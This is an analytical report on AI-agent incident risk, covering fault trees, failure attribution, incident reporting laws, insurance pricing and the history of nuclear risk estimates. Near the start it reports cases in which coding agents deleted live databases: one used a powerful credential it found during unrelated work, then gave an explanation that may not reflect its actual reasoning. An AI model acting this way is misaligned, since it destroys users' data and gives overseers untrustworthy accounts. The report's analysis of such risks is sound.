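The accounts disagree in places. Crane says Railway's tokens all had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says the deletion destroyed the backups on the volume. Abdelwahab says it made backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data, though Abdelwahab doesn't say from which copy. Each company had reason to blame the other, so the points they agree on, such as the overpowered token and the immediate deletion, are the most reliable.

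When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to its actions, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the record of the command.

The software company's fault tree already includes a credential that bypasses the reviewer and can delete the backups. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may search for such a credential during work unrelated to the live database. If the company had counted only its 12,000 migrations as exposure, it would have to add the 108,000 routine editing sessions, unless it could prevent agents in those sessions from accessing any powerful credential.

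The case also suggests adding a branch to the end of the event tree, in which the cloud provider recovers the data. If recovery worked half the time after a deletion with the credential, the company's expected losses would fall from 0.71 to about 0.41 a year. But PocketOS is too little evidence to estimate the recovery rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate from about 21% to 100%.

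The PocketOS case also cannot show how often agents find and misuse credentials, because that would require knowing in how many sessions an agent could have done so, both at PocketOS and at all the companies whose agents did nothing newsworthy. The case became public because PocketOS's founder wrote a widely read post about it. A company that quietly restored its data would probably not appear in any incident database.

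In another case, Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, traces the loss to a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems, and describes how he recovered the database. An analyst should include both this failure path and the previous one in a model, but can't conclude from one case of each that they are equally common.

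### Finding the step that went wrong

Reconstructing a path by hand takes time, so researchers are trying to automate part of the work. In failure attribution, a program reads the record of a failed run and identifies the earliest step that caused the failure. This is hard because a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*).

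Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested how accurately recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, could find the faulty step in records of failed runs. People had already labelled the faulty steps. The models were more accurate on short runs (9 steps on average) than on long ones (29 on average). *FALAT* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to guide the search for the faulty one.

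*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover. These later steps look worse than the click, so a program that scores each step separately tends to identify one of them as the cause of the failure. The paper's method, SOAP, assigns some of the blame for a suspicious step to the earlier steps it depends on.

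| Method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a recent model (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The test sets are too small for the table to show which method is best. The percentages for long runs in the first row are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests only 28 runs, and 10 correct answers out of 28 have a 95% interval of about 21% to 54%. Results also depend heavily on the type of run. SOAP's accuracy ranged from 23% to 62% on three further test sets. On another set of failures, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28–31% for a structured analysis and only 2–4% for a model that judges the whole run.

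When *FALAT* misses the exact step, it usually picks one nearby, which can still save time by showing a person where to start reading. Zheng and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on a small model's internal activity often located the step better than the model's own answers did. They conclude that the models encode information that their answers don't reflect. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of their advantage.

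For a failure-path model, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose 70 of the company's 100 failed runs began when the agent misread its environment, and 30 began with a badly written command. If the program attributes half of those 70 failures to a later command, the company will count 35 misreadings and 65 bad commands, and will probably try to fix the commands first, even though misreadings started more of the failures.

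Some causes of an incident are outside the agent's run. In the PocketOS case, a program that perfectly identified causes within the run might pick the agent's decision to delete a volume, but it couldn't pick the creation of a token with too many permissions, which happened before the run began, or the lack of a delay in Railway's system.

### Probabilities from the news

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) try to build a probabilistic model directly from incident reports. They use a small language model to extract the AI system, its purpose, the hazard, the causes and the people at risk from news items in the OECD's archive. They chose the language model by testing three on 100 human-labelled items. A program then counts how often the extracted terms occur together and turns the counts into probabilities that users can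 query.

In one example, a facial recognition system has a probability of 0.333 of being an "unacceptable" risk under the categories of the EU's AI Act, 0.167 each for "high" and "limited", and 0.333 for "minimal". These are shares of the news items about facial recognition, not probabilities that a system will cause harm, because the archive doesn't record systems that worked without incident. The four values could come from as few as six items.

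The paper also mislabels its formula for linking causes. The formula divides the number of items that mention both a source and a target by the number that mention the source. This gives the probability of the target given the source, but the paper labels it as the probability of the source given the target. If 100 items mention poor training, 50 mention a wrongly rejected job applicant and 40 mention both, the probability of a wrongful rejection given poor training is 40%, while the probability of poor training given a wrongful rejection is 80%.

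Selective reporting can distort even the share of incidents attributed to each cause. Suppose coding agents cause 1,000 deletions, 900 by mistaking one database for another and 100 by using a credential they found. If the press covers 1% of the first kind and 10% of the second, an archive of press reports will contain 9 cases of the first and 10 of the second. The use of found credentials will then appear to cause 53% of deletions instead of 10%.

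Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or insufficient set of news items could undermine the results, and present the system as a proof of concept. The system could help an analyst search for causes that occur together, much as STPA helps find scenarios, but the probabilities would have to come from elsewhere. Similarly, an OECD study of trends in its monitor tracks each topic's share of coverage, which can fall even while the number of cases rises.

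### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reports could reveal cases that never reach the press. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Reports required by these laws should also depend less on whether a victim chooses to go public.

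The laws cover few of the events discussed here. They apply to model developers, so the software company wouldn't have to report anything its coding agent did. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as one that causes more than $1 billion of damage, except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor a destructive command that a reviewer stopped would qualify.

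Neither law requires developers to report exposure alongside incidents, so the reports won't provide an incident rate. Developers that monitor their agents already have some of the missing exposure data. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53 also leaves the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, so it doesn't specify how a developer should use the reports to estimate risk.

Trout and colleagues want the US government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as it already does for cyber incidents, and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation. An anonymous database might collect the near misses that companies now keep to themselves. Calculating an incident rate would still require the number of sessions, preferably split by what the agent could do.

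## Insurance pricing and claims

An insurer has a list of every policy it has sold, including those that never led to a claim, so unlike outsiders who count news reports, it knows the exposure as well as the number of losses. Claims are still an incomplete record, because customers don't claim for losses below their deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) or outside their policy's coverage. There are also very few claims for AI agents so far.

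### From losses to a premium

Car insurers measure exposure in car-years. One car insured for a year is one car-year, and so are two cars insured for six months each. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook written by actuaries, multiplies claim frequency (an incident rate that counts claims) by average severity to get the *pure premium*, which is the expected loss per unit of exposure.

For the software company, the unit could be one year of running the coding agent. The original fault tree gives 0.12 losses a year, and the earlier range of costs for losing the data has a mean of about €1.2 million. The pure premium is therefore €144,000 a year. If one credential can defeat both safeguards, the frequency rises to 0.71 losses a year and the pure premium to €852,000.

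The insurer's payment depends on the policy's deductible and limit. With a deductible of €100,000 and a limit of €1 million, the insurer pays €400,000 of a €500,000 loss and €1 million of a €5 million loss. A low limit therefore leaves the customer with most of a very large loss, in this case €4 million. For simplicity, the examples below assume that every loss costs €1.2 million and that the insurer pays all of it.

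An insurer that charged only the pure premium would have nothing for its expenses and could run out of money in a bad year. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, add a loading for tail losses:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss, and CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ. In one worked case, Xu and colleagues set θ to 0.05 and λ to 0.3, and two customers with the same expected loss pay very different premiums.

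| | 12% chance of one €1.2 million loss | About 120 losses of €1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | €144,000 | €144,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | €1.2 million | about €171,000 |
| Premium | about €511,000 | about €203,000 |

The tail loading makes up 70% of the first premium. It restores some of the information that Kaplan and Garrick said is lost when analysts reduce a risk to its mean.

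### Using the company's own record

Insurers usually group similar customers into a class and charge them a common rate, but customers within a class still differ. Credibility weighting adjusts the rate for a customer's own record:

estimate = Z × customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate, with Z = n / (n + K)

Here *n* is the number of years in the record, and *K* is the number of years of data that the prior rate is worth. *Loss Data Analytics* gives *K* as the average variance of one customer's results from year to year, divided by the variance of the true rates among customers. A larger *K* gives the record less weight, so the record gets little weight when results vary a lot by chance and more when customers differ a lot from each other.

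If the insurer takes the fault tree's 0.12 losses a year as its prior rate and treats that estimate as worth 4.17 years of data, then after one year the observed loss rate gets a weight of Z = 1/(1 + 4.17), or 0.19.

| First year | Calculation | New estimate | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.12 | 0.29 a year | about €348,000 |
| No losses | 0.19 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.12 | 0.097 a year | about €116,000 |

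One loss more than doubles the estimate, while a clean year reduces it by about a fifth.

The figure of 4.17 reflects an assumption about how much customers differ. If each customer's losses follow a Poisson distribution, and the true rates among customers follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, credibility weighting gives exactly the same estimate as Bayes' theorem. The prior rate is α/β, *K* equals β, and the estimate after *n* years with *k* losses is (α + k)/(β + n). With the example's values of α = 0.5 and β = 4.17, about 90% of customers have true rates between 0.0005 and 0.46 losses a year, and about 1.5% have rates above 0.71. The insurer is therefore assuming that very few customers have a credential as dangerous as the one in the second fault tree.

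An insurer that considered the two fault trees equally likely would start from 0.415 losses a year. The formula gives a *K* of about 4.8, and a clean year lowers the estimate to 0.34. Its pure premium would then be about 3.5 times the first insurer's after the same clean year. An underwriter (the person who decides whether to offer cover and on what terms) could avoid this disagreement by asking what the credential can delete.

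The same method works with sessions instead of years, which is useful when a customer's usage changes. For this company, 4.17 years is 500,000 sessions. If it doubled its usage to 240,000 sessions a year, one year's record would get a weight of 0.32. At its present usage, its record would get half the weight after 4.17 years and 90% after about 38 years.

### When customers depend on one model

If losses are independent, an insurer with many customers can hold less than €1.2 million for each. With 1,000 customers like the software company, losses in the worst 5% of years average about €169,000 per customer, not far above the expected €144,000, so insurance can cost much less than the €511,000 calculated for a single customer.

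The benefit largely disappears if one cause can hit all the customers at once, as when a developer releases a faulty update to a model they all use. It is the portfolio's version of a common-cause failure. Xu and colleagues suppose that such a shock occurs with probability *q*. The average claim per customer is μ₀ without the shock and μ₁ with it. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim doesn't fall to zero but to

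q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a faulty update that makes half of all customers lose their data. The average claim is €144,000 in a normal year and €600,000 in a year with the update. The difference between the two kinds of year gives the average claim a standard deviation of about €64,000, which adding customers does not reduce.

| Customers | Standard deviation of the average claim, no shared shock | With the shared shock |
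|---|---|---|
| 100 | €39,000 | €75,000 |
| 1,000 | €12,300 | €65,100 |
| 100,000 | €1,200 | €63,900 |

The shock raises the expected claim by only 6%, to about €153,000. But an insurer with 1,000 customers would owe about €600 million in the year of the faulty update. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below μ₁ by some fixed margin, its chance of ruin is at least *q* in the limit as the number of customers grows. Adding customers doesn't help because each one brings another claim in the same bad year.

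Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the business market for access to models, so a fault in one model could affect many customers at once. As an example, they cite a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew a week later. A court ruling that made deployers liable for more kinds of harm would also raise many customers' losses at once, even if they used different models.

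Many application developers keep a second provider's model as a backup. This helps if the first model goes offline, but not if it is still running and deleting data.

For now, insurers control this risk with low limits and by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. These exclusions are hard to apply. Trout and colleagues note that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a loss. When the company's agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the model has made an error, but the out-of-date label or the powerful credential may have contributed. A broad reading of the exclusion could remove most of the cover the company wanted to buy.

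### The market in 2026

Most insurers took on the risk of AI agents without pricing it. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exposure is concentrated in policies for cyber incidents, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors.

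Insurers have started to state whether their policies cover AI. A standard form that took effect in January 2026 lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Other insurers, including CFC, have added wording that explicitly covers AI. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers were moving from policies that didn't mention AI to policies with either explicit cover or absolute exclusions.

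General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so the January form wouldn't affect cover for the software company's own lost data. The company would more likely claim on its cyber policy. But Xu and colleagues point out that existing cyber and software insurance mainly covers breaches, outages and professional errors. A deletion by the customer's own agent, using a valid credential, may not count as any of these.

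A few insurers sell dedicated AI policies or add AI extensions to older policies. The dedicated policies have limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe the new products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, but think limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

Nobody yet has the claims history normally used to set a price. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. This suggests that losses are no longer unusual, but the survey result can't be converted into a frequency, because one professional may have thousands of customers, and it doesn't measure severity. In November, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change how they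 underwrite and price.

### Tests instead of claims

Insurers usually enter a new market with low limits, collect claims for some years and then refine their prices. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for agents because claims records go out of date too quickly. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length would double 12 times before the software company's own record had half the weight in setting its premium.

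They propose to price from tests, using

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Tests under normal conditions supply the probability, incident data and red-teaming supply the severity, and the volume of use supplies the exposure. The last three factors in the numerator adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance of many claims at once. Tests have an advantage over claims because they apply to one customer's system instead of an industry average and describe that system as it is now.

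The argument that records go out of date is sound, but a failure rate from staged tasks doesn't measure how often failures occur per ordinary session, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Trout and colleagues also say that red-teaming shows the upper end of severity. It can show that a loss of a certain size is possible, but not that a larger one is impossible. The formula could also count safeguards twice if the insurer tests the system with its safeguards on and then gives a discount for having them.

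The adjustment factors would have to come largely from judgement. Suppose they are 0.8 for the company's safeguards, 1.2 for its industry and 1.5 for the chance of shared losses, and that profit is 10% of the final premium. The pure premium of €144,000 then becomes a final premium of €230,400. If each factor were a third below its correct value, the correct premium would be over three times as high.

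*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses test results in place of claims throughout a simulated economy. An agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in a sandbox, software checked for failures and broken rules, and a fixed procedure turned the results into financial losses for 300 imaginary firms. By the end, 84% of the firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it wasn't. The failures came from a real agent, but the fixed procedure determined the losses, so insurers can't use the simulation to learn what a real failure would cost.

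An insurer can combine tests and claims by using the test result as the prior rate in the credibility formula and adjusting it as claims data comes in. *K* should then depend on how well earlier test results predicted claims, so insurers need to keep records of both for the same customers. When a customer changes to a new model, the insurer can rerun the tests and give the old claims less weight.

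### The case for pooling claims

A single insurer may take a long time to collect enough claims for an accurate estimate. *Loss Data Analytics* calculates that an insurer should expect at least 1,537 claims to have a 95% chance that the observed number is within 5% of the expected number, if the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution. Estimating the total cost to the same accuracy takes more data because claims vary in size. If claim sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 3, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the minimum rises to 6,147 expected claims.

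If each company averages 0.12 losses a year, an insurer would need about 12,800 companies to collect 1,537 claims in one year. If the records are useful for only four months, it would need about 38,400. Because records age so quickly, insurers have a reason to pool them, so that they can collect enough claims before the data go out of date. The calculation treats losses as independent, so 1,000 claims caused by a single faulty update would provide far less information than 1,000 separate losses.

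Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and claims. They argue that an insurer gains little by keeping data secret if the data soon loses its value, and that error rates are less sensitive than the details of a cyberattack. US law already allows insurers to pool claims data, so they consider competition the main obstacle. Cyber insurers kept their data to themselves for years, and several large ones began sharing it only in 2021.

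An encouraging precedent comes from anesthesiology, where insurers and doctors began analyzing closed malpractice claims together. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Anesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although equipment and training also changed over that period.

A shared database would be most useful for pricing if it included customers without claims. The fields that Trout and colleagues propose cover the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the causes, but not the amount of use. Insurers could add usage data from their policy records, along with each agent's permissions.

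### Pricing from an agent's actions

A customer's risk depends on what its agent does, which logs record in detail. Xu and colleagues propose *trace-economic underwriting*, which prices each task from its trace (the sequence of tool calls and messages), the customer's assets, and the policy's terms.

Fixed rules give every action five scores. They cover how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the action occurs, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused any harm. The rules multiply the irreversibility score by a weighted sum of the other four. Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0 and therefore adds nothing, while a permanent deletion has the maximum of 1. The trace's overall risk, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. A formula then converts R into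 a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aR + b))

The default values are a = 6 and b = −3. In one worked example, an agent reads six files, edits some code, tests it, runs a migration on a live database and checks the result. The migration scores 0.62 and almost every other step scores zero, so R is 0.29 and *p* is 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450 and the premium for this one task is about $12,300.

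The software company runs 12,000 migrations a year. If they were all like this one, the default values would predict about 2,650 failures and a total premium of about $148 million, while the company's own expected loss is €144,000. The difference shows how much the results depend on fitting *a* and *b* to each kind of work. Xu and colleagues say that insurers must do this fitting and that their own results aren't final rates.

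The main pricing result comes from a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 tasks. Charging all users of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, while pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. But the simulation first drew a hidden probability of failure for each task, then created the action scores by adding a little noise to it, and calculated the expected loss from the same probability. The trace score therefore had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the quantity it was supposed to predict. The experiment shows that trace pricing works well if traces reveal risk this clearly, but it doesn't show that real traces do so.

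On 5,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple model that counted the tools used reached 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues accept the slightly lower AUC because customers and claims staff can check how the rules produced a score. The test measured how well the score predicts failed coding tasks, which don't necessarily cause insured losses.

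Xu and colleagues also report large reductions in pricing error on 1,000 real traces, but the dollar losses still came from their own rules. An expert who had seen the suggested answers accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes. This supports the rules as reasonable judgements, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the dollar amounts are right.

Insurers have reason to distinguish between customers regardless of these figures. Suppose one company expects 0.12 losses a year and another 0.71, which amount to €144,000 and €852,000. An insurer that doesn't ask about their credentials charges both the average, €498,000, as a pure premium. The safer company may decide not to buy, which leaves the insurer with the riskier one and forces it to charge €852,000. Economists call this adverse selection. The insurer could prevent it here by asking one question about credentials, and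 traces could help where the differences are harder to ask about.

Traces can also help prevent losses. In the experiment on 1,000 real traces, a rule sent a task for review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, with 18.8% of tasks reviewed. Changing the price alone did not change these losses. The dollar amounts again came from the rules, but the software company can apply the same principle. If a destructive command has a 2% chance of coinciding with a failed backup, the expected loss is €24,000. A review that costs €80 and catches 95% of such commands is clearly worthwhile, but reviewing every file the agent reads would not be.

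### Which agents can be priced

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent from its traces only if it has a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Their theorem compares the error of a price based on the product alone with the error of a price that also uses the customer and the trace. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reduction in squared error is at least

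Δ − C × B² × R² × √((d log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

Δ measures how much expected losses differ among tasks done with the same product. If they don't differ, traces have nothing to add. The rest of the expression allows for errors in learning from *n* past tasks. *B* is the largest possible loss, *R* now limits the size of the trace data, *d* is the number of features the insurer uses, and *C* is an unspecified constant. The reduction is certain to be positive once *n* is large enough, roughly in proportion to

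B⁴ × R⁴ × d / Δ²

An agent's defined role limits *d*. For example, if the role allows at most 50 actions and an insurer records five features for each, *d* is at most 250. If the agent may do anything, *d* has no such limit.

The theorem assumes that losses have a maximum, which a policy limit guarantees. It also assumes that expected losses are a linear function of the features, which is convenient but may be wrong. The hardest assumption to accept is that tasks are independent and come from the same distribution. A new model changes the distribution, and a faulty update makes losses dependent, as Xu and colleagues' own result about shared shocks shows.

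The theorem gives a number of tasks that would be enough, not the smallest number that could work, so it doesn't prove that an insurer can't price a general-purpose agent. Xu and colleagues agree that prediction isn't impossible in principle.

The number is also far too high to be a practical guide. Suppose all of the company's losses happen during migrations, so that each migration has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. Even with *C*, *R* and *d* all set to 1, the expression gives about 10²² sessions. For destructive commands, which occur in about 1% of migrations, it gives about 10 billion. But a month of logs would be enough to show that migrations produce more of these commands than routine edits do.

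Xu and colleagues' contractual argument for defined roles is stronger. Without a defined role, a customer can't know which activities the premium covers, and claims staff can't check whether the insurer put a task in the right risk group. If the software company insured its agent for code edits and migrations and then let it pay suppliers, the agent would be doing work the insurer hadn't priced. A policy that named the agent's tasks and permissions would make this clear before anyone filed a claim.

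## How the two approaches fared in older industries

Nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and self-driving cars have all been in use long enough to compare risk estimates with outcomes. The best-known comparison seems to favor insurers over modellers, though the sources behind its figures support a weaker conclusion. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt (a reactor's fuel overheating and melting) at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, and that later evidence proved the insurers more accurate.

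### Where the nuclear estimates came from

The figure of 1 in 400 comes from a 1981 report published by the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In it, Chernick and colleagues designed an insurance pool to pay for decommissioning reactors after accidents. No insurer had stated a probability, so they worked one out from the premiums:

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

R is the premium for a reactor-year, F is the share of losses that comes from the largest claims, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses and S is the most the insurer would pay. A adjusts for investment income, refunds and similar items. For one property policy, the premium was $1 million to $1.75 million, F was 75%, N was 30% and S was $300 million. If A is 1, the probability is between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. After comparing several policies, Chernick and colleagues settled on an estimate of about 1 in 400, with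 a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

The insurers' figure of 1 in 400 comes from premiums set in 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, US light-water reactors (the standard commercial type) had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident of the relevant kind. That record alone gives a similar rate, so the insurers' figure is no evidence that they predicted the accident.

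Earlier premiums are a better test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the same plant. For damage to the public above $40 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million of cover, and about 58% of that premium was available to pay claims. This implies an annual probability of about 1 in 1,700. For an accident with Three Mile Island's $25 million in damage claims, Wood gets about 1 in 1,060 from the premiums and 1 in 33,000 from the Reactor Safety Study.

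The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one by then was 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the study's rate, so the insurers did better on this test. But the test includes only one accident, and premiums don't depend only on probability. Wood reports that the manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The insurers would therefore have charged the same for the top layer even if they had thought such an accident almost impossible.

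The estimates also describe different events.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums, from Wood | 1973 | $25 million of damage to the public | 1 in 1,060 |
| Reactor Safety Study, from Wood | 1975 | $25 million of damage to the public | 1 in 33,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums, from Chernick and colleagues | 1981 | Roughly, an accident that closes the reactor for good | 1 in 400 |

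Trout treats the last figure as a frequency of core damage. Chernick and colleagues warn that the figure isn't strictly comparable with estimates in the Reactor Safety Study, which focused on accidents that could harm people outside the plant and assumed that costly damage to the reactor itself was much more common.

### What the accident record shows

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The total is three if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event, and five if they count separately. The table uses 15,000 reactor-years.

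| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors to February 1981 | 1 | 517 | 1 in 517 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 93 |
| World to 2011, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| World to 2011, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |

(The last interval is too narrow, because it treats the Fukushima reactors as independent when one tsunami disabled all three.)

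Judged against the worldwide accident record, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too low by a factor of about 4 to 7. The insurers' 1 in 400 was too high by a factor of about 7 to 13, so it was no closer. Devanney, in *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap*, puts total experience at about 22,500 reactor-years. Three accidents would then be a rate of 1 in 7,500 reactor-years, which is closer still to the study's figure.

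The insurers' figure may still have been reasonable for the American reactors of 1981. US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, while a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. The risk may have fallen because operators changed their training and equipment after Three Mile Island, but the estimate may also have been too high to begin with, and the record doesn't show which. The Reactor Safety Study was based on two American plants, and its analysts did not intend it to predict accidents in a Soviet design like Chernobyl's.

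Trout's evidence that the insurers were right is the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992). It infers each year's risk from near misses, using a method described below, so it isn't an independent count of accidents.

Other reassessments find larger errors in the models because they measure accidents by cost instead of core damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* finds that core damage happened roughly three to five times as often as a conservative model figure of 1 in 10,000 would suggest, but that the models underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as expensive as Three Mile Island within 10 years and one as expensive as Chernobyl within 27. Such forecasts are hard to refute because, even if this one was right, a decade without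 an accident as expensive as Three Mile Island was as likely as a decade with one.

### The case for the Reactor Safety Study

Before the Reactor Safety Study, officials relied on expert opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 poll of experts put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. Such an accident was worse than a core melt alone because the containment building also failed. The study replaced the poll with written sequences of failures that critics could examine and correct.

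Those sequences were more useful than the total. Regulators at the time concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and routine upsets contributed more to the risk, especially when operators made mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An operator who had read the study in 1975 would have had good reason to practice for a similar accident.

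The study's treatment of uncertainty was much weaker. It gave a 90% interval of a factor of five in each direction, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. According to an NRC history, limited data made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with unwarranted assurance. In 1977 the NRC appointed outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They reported in 1978 that the uncertainties were "greatly understated" and that they couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Reports Summary Wash 1400* also credits the study with making reactor safety analysis more rational and mapping many accident sequences.

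In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island revived interest in the method. GAO, the congressional audit office, later said the NRC should use such estimates to supplement its engineering analysis, but not as the sole or primary basis for decisions. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety, though its effect is hard to separate from that of better equipment and training.

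### Scoring near misses

According to a briefing to the NRC, Lewis's group also recommended making more use of operating records, which led the agency to set up an accident-precursor analysis program. A precursor is a real event that could have become an accident if something else had gone wrong. The analyst puts the event into an event tree, treats what happened as given, and calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

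The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that turns out to have been broken for six months. The analyst sets its chance of working to zero and recalculates the risk of core damage. The NRC describes a real case from 1993, in which an operator at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor set valves so that water bypassed both of the coolers that remove heat after a shutdown. For about three hours, several safety systems would have had no way to shed heat if the plant had needed them. No accident followed, so a count of accidents would not include the event.

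Adding up the results gives an estimated accident rate:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / exposure

Here each *p* is the chance that one precursor would have ended in core damage. In the first study, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined 169 events from 1969 to 1979. The NRC (1982) reported an estimated rate of core damage as high as 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 220. Three major contributors were Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco and a cable fire at Browns Ferry. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reactor core, so its *p* was 1. In a record of fewer than 500 reactor-years, that one event adds at least 2 per 1,000 to the estimated rate.

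The industry's safety institute, INPO, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. The NRC (1983) describes some of the reasons for the difference. INPO gave credit for repairs made after past accidents, which is reasonable in a forecast but not in a description of the 1970s. It also added reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from 1979 to 1982, which automatically lowers the rate. INPO's objection that the event trees left out equipment the plants had is more persuasive, because omitting a safeguard from the tree makes near misses look closer to disaster than they were.

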